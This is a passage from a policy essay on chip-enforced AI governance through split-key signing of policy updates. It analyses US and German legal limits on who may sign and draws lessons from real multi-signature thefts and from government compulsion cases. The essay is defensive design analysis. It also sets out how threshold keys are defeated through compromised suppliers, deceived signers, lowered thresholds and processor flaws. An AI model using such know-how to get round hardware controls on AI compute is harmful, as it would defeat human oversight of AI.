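*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) would be an obstacle if Congress instead described signing as administrative work and gave it to an official it trusts. A budget law had required the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. Congress could remove the comptroller general only for listed reasons and by a joint resolution, which a president could veto. The Supreme Court held that even this limited removal power gave Congress too much control over someone who was executing a law.

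A 1991 case is even closer to a policy key. Congress had leased two Washington airports to a regional authority on the condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The Court rejected the arrangement, even though the regional authority had formally created the board itself. Congress can't exercise executive power and must pass a law to exercise legislative power, so the veto was invalid whichever kind of power it was.

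A court ruling that bars an office from signing would not change the number of signatures the chips require. Suppose a country's chips required signatures from four of five bodies: three agencies, a court panel and a legislative office. If a court barred the legislative office from signing, the other four would all have to sign every update, so each would have a veto. If a second ruling barred the court panel, only three lawful signers would remain and nobody could lawfully issue an update again. The constitutional questions therefore need answers before the signing rule is built into the chips.

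### Judges as signers

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts the power to decide cases and controversies. Since the 1790s, federal judges have declined to give presidents general legal advice or to make rulings that an official could revise. A request to approve a nationwide ceiling on training runs has no defendant and no dispute about a particular person, so a judge might reasonably say it isn't a case.

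Judges can sometimes work outside the courts. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold a commission that wrote sentencing guidelines and had to include at least three federal judges among its seven voting members. The president appointed them and could remove them from the commission for cause, though not from their judgeships. The Court accepted this because the judges weren't acting as a court and because sentencing is close to what judges do every day. It also warned that Congress may not give the judiciary tasks that belong more properly to another branch. Approving limits on AI chips is much further from a judge's ordinary work than sentencing is.

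The FISA Court is a better model because approving a search in advance is a traditional judicial task. An update that cut off one named customer would resemble a search warrant, since it would have a target, a set of facts and a legal test. A general rule is less like a warrant, but there is some precedent for reviewing one. Under Section 702 of FISA, the court has reviewed each year the procedures agencies use to select foreign targets abroad, without ruling on each target. Boasberg said that judges end up writing opinions on broad programmes of this kind.

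Judges would still face pressure. President Trump said that Judge Boasberg should be impeached over an immigration case. The Chief Justice publicly defended Boasberg, who was still chief judge of his district court in March 2026.

### Agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The head of an independent agency no longer has comparable protection. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them their service was inconsistent with his priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this restriction was unconstitutional, overturning a 91-year-old precedent.

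The reasoning applies well beyond the FTC. An agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", in language quoted by the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Signing a rule that limits what private chip owners may compute fits that description closely, so the president would probably have to be able to dismiss at will any agency head who signed such rules. If the five-signer country were the United States, the president would then control all three of its agencies.

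The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep in place an order protecting Fed governor Lisa Cook from removal while her lawsuit continues, according to Ballotpedia. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new chip agency would have no such history.

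*Slaughter* left open how far Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the president can remove, from being fired. The Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint such officers, so in theory judges could appoint a signer with some job security. But an inferior officer must be supervised. The signature adds little if a department head can tell the signer what to sign, and a court may decide that a signer whom nobody can direct isn't an inferior officer.

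### What American law does allow

Congress could make a court order a legal precondition for some updates. A chip could enforce this by requiring both the executive's signature and a court order signed electronically by the court. The judge would be deciding a case and authenticating the result, which courts already do. (A court order that forces a company to sign, however, endangers a split key.) Court approval would suit any update that slows or stops a particular customer's chips, because that customer has a reason to fight it. An exemption for a friendly data centre is harder to handle this way, since nobody may be harmed enough to sue. Congress could require the court to appoint an outside lawyer to argue against every exemption. The FISA Court already has a version of this, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts'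 Activities* must include the number of such appointments each year.

Congress could also write the most important limits into law. A statute could forbid rules that name individual customers, fix the range within which the training ceiling may move, and require manufacturers to build both limits into the chip. The president could then adjust the ceiling but not remove the range. Changing the statute would take both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. However, a mistake in the silicon would remain until new chips replaced the old ones.

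An expiry date in a statute gives Congress influence over a power without requiring its signature. In March 2020, the government's expanded power to demand business records under FISA lapsed because Congress had not renewed it. The law went back to its narrower 1998 wording, with exceptions for some existing investigations. The government filed only three business-records applications in 2025, and the court modified all three. A baseline ruleset would work in much the same way, since it too would take effect without anyone's approval. Presidents can threaten to veto a replacement, but they can't keep the old power in force alone.

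Reporting rules are even safer legally because they leave the decision with the executive. The law could require the president to send each update to Congress two weeks before it takes effect. Confidential parts could become public later, but existing reports show that the delay can be long. IPCO's figures for 2024 came out in December 2025. On that schedule, the public would have learned of an exemption from January 2024 only after seven more quarterly updates. The Justice Department was faster and sent Congress its 2025 figures in April 2026. In Germany, the latest public surveillance report that the Bundestag cited in 2026 covered 2023. A chip could enforce a publication deadline by blocking the renewal of a confidential rule until the rule's full text appeared in a public log.

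A commission's voting rules could also require agreement from the minority party. Most commissions give the president's party only a bare majority of seats, so a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, including quorums. A chip could directly check for signatures from four members of a five-member commission.

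If the FTC had needed four votes to act, the recent dismissal of its two Democrats would have left it deadlocked instead of under the president's control. Deadlock is the right result for a new exemption, but if renewals also needed four votes, the president could stop the chips by firing two people. A president could also nominate compliant members of the other party, although the Senate would have to confirm them.

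Even a minority-party observer for chip policy should work inside Congress, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that two officers of Congress could not sit on the Federal Election Commission, even as non-voting members, since their presence could influence an executive body. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that the Court said in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The observer could receive every file in advance, have engineers test it and warn the public, but could not block it.

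The most promising combination for the United States is a statutory ban on rules aimed at named customers and a requirement for a court order before any exception. These measures would make it much harder to slow an opposition party's chips, and neither depends on an official whom the president can dismiss. They would do less to prevent a secret exemption.

### Approvers that parliament appoints

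A democracy can let its legislature choose the second approver, as Germany does with the G10 Commission, which reviews surveillance orders. The commission's members are independent and take no instructions, and a ministry must cancel an order if they object. American lawmakers could hardly appoint such a body under *Bowsher*, but Germany's constitution expressly lets bodies appointed by parliament replace the courts in reviewing this kind of surveillance. The provision covers only letters, post and telecommunications, so a policy key would probably need its own constitutional basis.

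In October 2024, Germany's Constitutional Court found parts of the rules on bulk interception unconstitutional and gave lawmakers until the end of 2026 to fix them. The government responded with a draft law that would also consolidate oversight of the intelligence services under the Independent Control Council, which already oversees the foreign intelligence service. Rath (2026) writes in *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* that the council would supervise both the foreign and domestic services in a "court-like" way.

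A single approver with full-time staff may understand more than several part-time ones, but a faction would need to capture only that one body. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues that the reform of Germany's intelligence law weakens independent oversight while giving the intelligence services unprecedented powers (Kelber (2026), in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*). Reporters Without Borders accepts that a reform was necessary but objects that it had ten days to comment on the draft (Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*). The amended bill went to a roll-call vote on 13 November 2026, according to the Bundestag's report (Hausding (2026), in *Reform der Nachrichtendienstrechts*).

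Parliamentary appointment also provides less independence from the executive than it seems to. The Bundestag elects the control panel by majority vote, the panel appoints the commission, and the chancellor normally leads the parties that hold the majority. A governing coalition could therefore give a parliament's share of a policy key to its own supporters without breaking any rule.

Electing the signer by a two-thirds vote would give the opposition a say. The Bundestag elects its share of Constitutional Court judges this way. In July 2025 it called off such an election because the governing parties disagreed about one candidate, and the vote didn't take place until September. A chip's three-month rules could expire during a similar delay, so a signer whose term has ended should stay in office until a successor arrives.

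## How split keys have failed through theft, deception and compulsion

Many cryptocurrency firms use multi-signature wallets, which release money only after k of n listed keys have signed, much as an AI chip would count signatures on a policy update. Thieves have attacked these firms much harder than anyone is known to have attacked the internet's root key. Several of the largest losses were from bridges, services that lock coins on one blockchain and issue matching coins on another.

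| Case | Signatures needed | Approximate loss | What the attackers got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin bridge, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | $620 million | one company's network, which led to all five keys |
| Harmony's Horizon bridge, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | $100 million | one company's key storage |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | $1.5 billion | the website where signers read what they were approving |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | $285 million | two signers, who approved in advance |
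| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | 1 of 1 | $292 million | the data that a single verifier relied on |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | $12 million | cause not yet published |

### Keys under common control

Ronin is the blockchain of the video game Axie Infinity. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators, the computers that held the bridge's keys. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the project's own account, an attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, used that person's access to enter the company's network, and took over all four. A fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf in November 2021, during a rush of new users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it to get the fifth signature.

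One break-in was enough to defeat a rule that seemed to require five. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user couldn't make a withdrawal. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million.

In its *Community Alert* (2022), Ronin blamed the small number of validators. It later planned to expand from nine to 21 and eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if other organisations run them. If Sky Mavis had run 12 of the 21, a breach of that one company could still have given an attacker a majority.

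A court panel could repeat the Axie DAO's mistake by letting the trade department sign routine renewals for it during a busy quarter. The chips would count two valid signatures even though the department had made both. Any such permission should expire automatically, and ideally no signer should be able to grant one.

Harmony, another blockchain company, stored the keys to its Horizon bridge itself. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, it said it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine could read more than one of them. The attacker still decrypted several. These precautions guarded against the compromise of one machine, but Harmony ran all the machines. The bridge also needed only two of five signatures, according to an outside security chief quoted in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. Requiring four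 signatures would have made the theft harder, but perhaps not by much for an intruder who already knew how to decrypt two keys from the same store.

### Signers who could not see what they signed

In the Bybit theft, the signers kept their keys and every signature was genuine. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required at least three people to approve transfers from its offline reserve wallet. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the request gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the signing website, and altered the site to mislead only Bybit's signers.

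The security firm Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean state hackers.

Extra signers add little protection when they all read the same false screen. Suppose a forged request has a 0.3 chance of fooling any one signer. If five signers check it independently, the chance that at least two are fooled is 0.47, and the chance that at least four are is 0.03. If all five rely on one website that either fools everyone or no one, the chance is 0.3 whether approval requires two signers or four.

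The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and sign with it, could have given them a second view of the request. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said the signers approved it without checking the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues are more sympathetic, because some devices can't display such a request in full. On those that can, the false request would have differed from a real one only in fields that few people can read. Bybit had also made a legitimate transfer of the same unusual type five weeks earlier.

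For a policy key, the equivalent would be a file that appears to lower the limit on training runs but actually replaces the list of signers. Five honest institutions could sign it if they all used the trade department's software to read it.

The theft from Drift, a derivatives exchange, relied on personal trust. The attackers first built relationships in person, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They then misled two of the five members of Drift's Security Council into signing harmful changes in advance, and those approvals never expired (BlockSec, 2026). On 1 April 2026 the attackers used the approvals to take over the council's powers.

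The council had changed its membership days earlier. Blockaid, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, reports that four of the five members were new and that approved changes took effect with no delay. New signers may not yet know what a normal request looks like, so a country that replaces several signers after an election should expect attempts to deceive them.

Automated signers are vulnerable too. Kelp DAO's bridge relied on a single automated verifier, run by the company LayerZero, to confirm that transfers on another blockchain had happened. In its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), LayerZero said that attackers had corrupted the servers that supplied the verifier's data. The verifier then approved a transfer that had never happened. A second verifier would have helped only if it had used different servers.

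### Thresholds set too low

Organisations often choose a low threshold because a higher one is inconvenient. Ronin settled on five of nine because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators could stop all withdrawals.

Kelp and LayerZero dispute who is responsible for Kelp's 1-of-1 rule. LayerZero at first blamed Kelp's choice of settings, while Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default (The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*, 2026). LayerZero later reported that Kelp had previously required two verifiers before cutting the number to one (Whale Alert's *LayerZero report*, 2026). LayerZero eventually conceded that it should not have served as the only verifier for such large sums, and it stopped supporting 1-of-1 rules (The Block's *LayerZero issues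 public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*).

Chip-policy signers would face similar pressure. If one HSM failed and the court panel was slow to respond, ministers could present lowering the threshold from 4 of 5 signatures to 3 of 5 as maintenance. Any such change should therefore need at least as many signatures as the most sensitive update.

A high threshold isn't enough either. Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, split its key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. In November 2026 a thief still took about $12 million with transactions signed by that key. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that Chainflip knew how the key was exposed but had not published its findings. One possible explanation is a flaw in software that all the validators ran. That would be the most worrying explanation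 for a policy key, because no threshold protects against such a flaw.

The largest theft on record involved automatic signing more than split keys. On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes, according to Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026). Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that nobody stole Binance's keys. Exchanges let their systems approve everyday withdrawals without human review, and Binance's systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. According to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the company says the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool.

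A court panel whose HSM automatically signed customers' licences would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because an intruder could edit the list of approved customers without access to the key. If all five signers' machines read the same list, the intruder would need to edit only one file.

### Failures that become public

These cases can't show how often split keys fail, because nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that have used them. Successes are also harder to count than failures. Anyone can see a theft from a public blockchain, but a signer who spots a false request and refuses it leaves no comparable record.

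The sample is also skewed towards one kind of attacker. The FBI or the companies involved have attributed five of the six thefts in the table, at least provisionally, to North Korean groups. These groups are outsiders who want money, so the cases provide much evidence about phishing and compromised suppliers but little about collusion. In the cases with a published explanation, the attackers stole from signers or deceived them, with no sign of bribery. A president trying to capture a policy key would have less need for deception, because he could appoint some of the signers.

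Cases of legal compulsion are even harder to count because many orders require secrecy. The three best-known cases became public because a company resisted or somebody leaked information.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software without that limit, which the phone would run only if Apple had signed it. The order applied only to this phone, but Apple refused, arguing that the court had no power to make it write the software and that the precedent would endanger other users.

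In a March filing, government lawyers suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred not to do the work itself. The FBI could then have signed other software too. The courts never settled the dispute, because the government withdrew its request after an outside party helped it open the phone.

If five independent companies had held shares of Apple's key under a 4-of-5 rule, the FBI would have needed orders against four of them, and any two could have delayed the signature by fighting in court. But each company would have had a weaker case than Apple, because American courts consider the burden on a third party when they order it to help. Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. A company that only had to approve a finished file could hardly have claimed a comparable burden.

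In the five-signer country, the president commands three agencies, so under a 4-of-5 rule the government would need to compel only one more signer, either the court panel or the legislative office. Under an all-branch rule it would have to compel both, and compelling the court panel would require a judge willing to tell other judges what to approve.

The San Bernardino case also shows the limits of any signing rule. The FBI got into the phone without Apple's signature, and a government that found a flaw in the guarantee processor could bypass all five signers.

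### Lavabit, 2013

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service that Ladar Levison ran in Texas. In the summer of 2013 the US government wanted to monitor one account, widely understood to be Edward Snowden's, who had leaked secret documents about American surveillance. A court ordered Levison to hand over the private keys that protected traffic between Lavabit and all its roughly 400,000 users. He first supplied them as 11 pages of nearly illegible 4-point type. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable electronic copy. Levison gave in after two days and shut down the service. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt ruling, mainly because he had not raised his objections properly in the lower court.

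If Levison had held only one share, he couldn't have surrendered the whole key. The government would have had to pursue enough other holders to reach the threshold, and some might have had better lawyers. But if they had all lived in the United States, the same court could probably have fined each of them.

Surrendering a key is more dangerous than being forced to use it once. A signer compelled to approve one policy update can still refuse the next, but a government that has collected k shares can sign later updates without the signers. An HSM that cannot export its share therefore helps against court orders as well as theft, because officials would need a new order for every update. That would give the signers more chances to object and the public more chances to find out.

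Levison's last resort, closing the service, would work badly for a policy key, because signers who destroyed their shares in protest could eventually stop everyone's chips.

### Britain's order to Apple, 2025

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups in its iCloud storage service, including those of users in other countries. The order was a technical capability notice, which can require a company to stay able to help with surveillance. Apple could not hand over data protected by its strongest setting, Advanced Data Protection, because that setting keeps the necessary keys on users' devices. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain the same month, and it challenged the order before a tribunal.

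In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand after talks with the American government. In October the *Financial Times* reported that ministers had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users.

Under Britain's double lock, a Judicial Commissioner must approve these notices. If the reports are accurate, this independent second approver agreed to the demand, and the strongest resistance came from Apple and a foreign government. This somewhat supports having one signer outside the country, despite the foreign influence that would bring.

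Splitting Apple's keys among several bodies would have made little difference, because Apple did not hold the keys to the protected backups. The pressure was on Apple to change the product's design. A government that could not persuade the court panel to sign might similarly order a chipmaker to build the next generation with a different list of signers. Existing chips would stay protected, but this would matter less as owners replaced them. A law that names the signers should therefore cover the list installed at the factory as well as the update file.

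### Independent checks on what an update does

Bybit's signers needed a way to check the request without relying on their supplier's website. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends calculating the request's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the hash shown on each signer's hardware wallet. For a policy key, each institution could build the update file from the rule's source text with its own tools and check that the file's hash matches everyone else's. If someone had tampered with the trade department's compiler, the department's hash would differ from the others.

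This would require up to five engineering teams, as well as software that compiles to exactly the same file on different machines. Someone would still have to read the source code and notice the exempt data centre.

A narrower file format would make that easier. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit used a wallet with far more functions than it needed, and that a simpler one could have shown signers a readable request. If ordinary policy updates could contain only a few fields, an HSM's screen could show that the ceiling falls from 100 to 80, that there are no exemptions and that the signers stay the same. This format would be less flexible, since a new kind of rule would need a rarer, more carefully reviewed type of update.

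Buying the signers' equipment from different suppliers would keep one compromised developer from deceiving all five institutions. It would also help protect against hidden HSM flaws, but it would cost more.

### Delays and second signatures

A delay before an update takes effect gives people time to discover a theft or deception. This works only if somebody is watching, which a public log would make possible. Even then, a signer's objection might never reach the chips.

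It would be safer to require every approver to sign twice, once to start a two-week wait and again at the end. The first signatures would expire if the second ones didn't follow. Drift's attackers could not then have relied on old approvals alone, and a deceived signer could correct the mistake by not signing again. A kidnapper would have to control a judge for two weeks instead of an hour.

Signing twice is slower, so urgent limits would still need a separate emergency route. The signers could also miss a renewal deadline at either signing.

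### Distance and duress signals

Placing signers in different cities makes it harder for one intruder or one group of soldiers to reach enough of them to produce a signature. During a coup, a court in another city might still be able to refuse to sign. Spreading signers across one country does little to protect them from the national government's legal orders.

A duress signal lets a threatened signer appear to cooperate while secretly calling for help. For example, the HSM could accept a second PIN that produces a normal signature and alerts the other signers. The signature has to be valid, because a coercer could detect a fake by checking it against the signer's public key or trying it on an ordinary chip. The alert is therefore useful only if there is still time to stop the update, which is another argument for signing twice.

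A coercer who knows about duress signals can discourage their use by threatening to punish the signer if the update fails for any reason. A signer could also raise a false alarm to block an unwelcome update without taking responsibility. Duress signals offer little help against a court order, since the government can lawfully keep up the pressure until it gets the second signature.

### A protected right to refuse

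The law could forbid anyone to dismiss, fine or prosecute a signer for refusing to approve an update, and could bar courts from ordering a signature. It should also forbid anyone to demand a signer's key share. A signer would have to publish reasons for refusing, perhaps with confidential details removed, so that the public could judge those reasons.

In the United States, this protection would be hard to extend to agency heads after *Trump v. Slaughter*. It could be strongest for the signers whom the president doesn't already control, but giving courts and Congress a share of the key would still face constitutional obstacles. In other countries, a legislature could protect all five signers, but a governing majority could usually repeal that protection unless it were in the constitution.

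Signers should have a right to refuse only new rules, exemptions and changes to the list of signers. They would have a duty to renew the baseline ruleset, so that they couldn't withhold renewals to extract concessions. A court could enforce that duty without forcing anyone to approve a policy. A government willing to ignore the law could still threaten a judge at home, but it would have to break the law openly or keep enough people silent until the update took effect.
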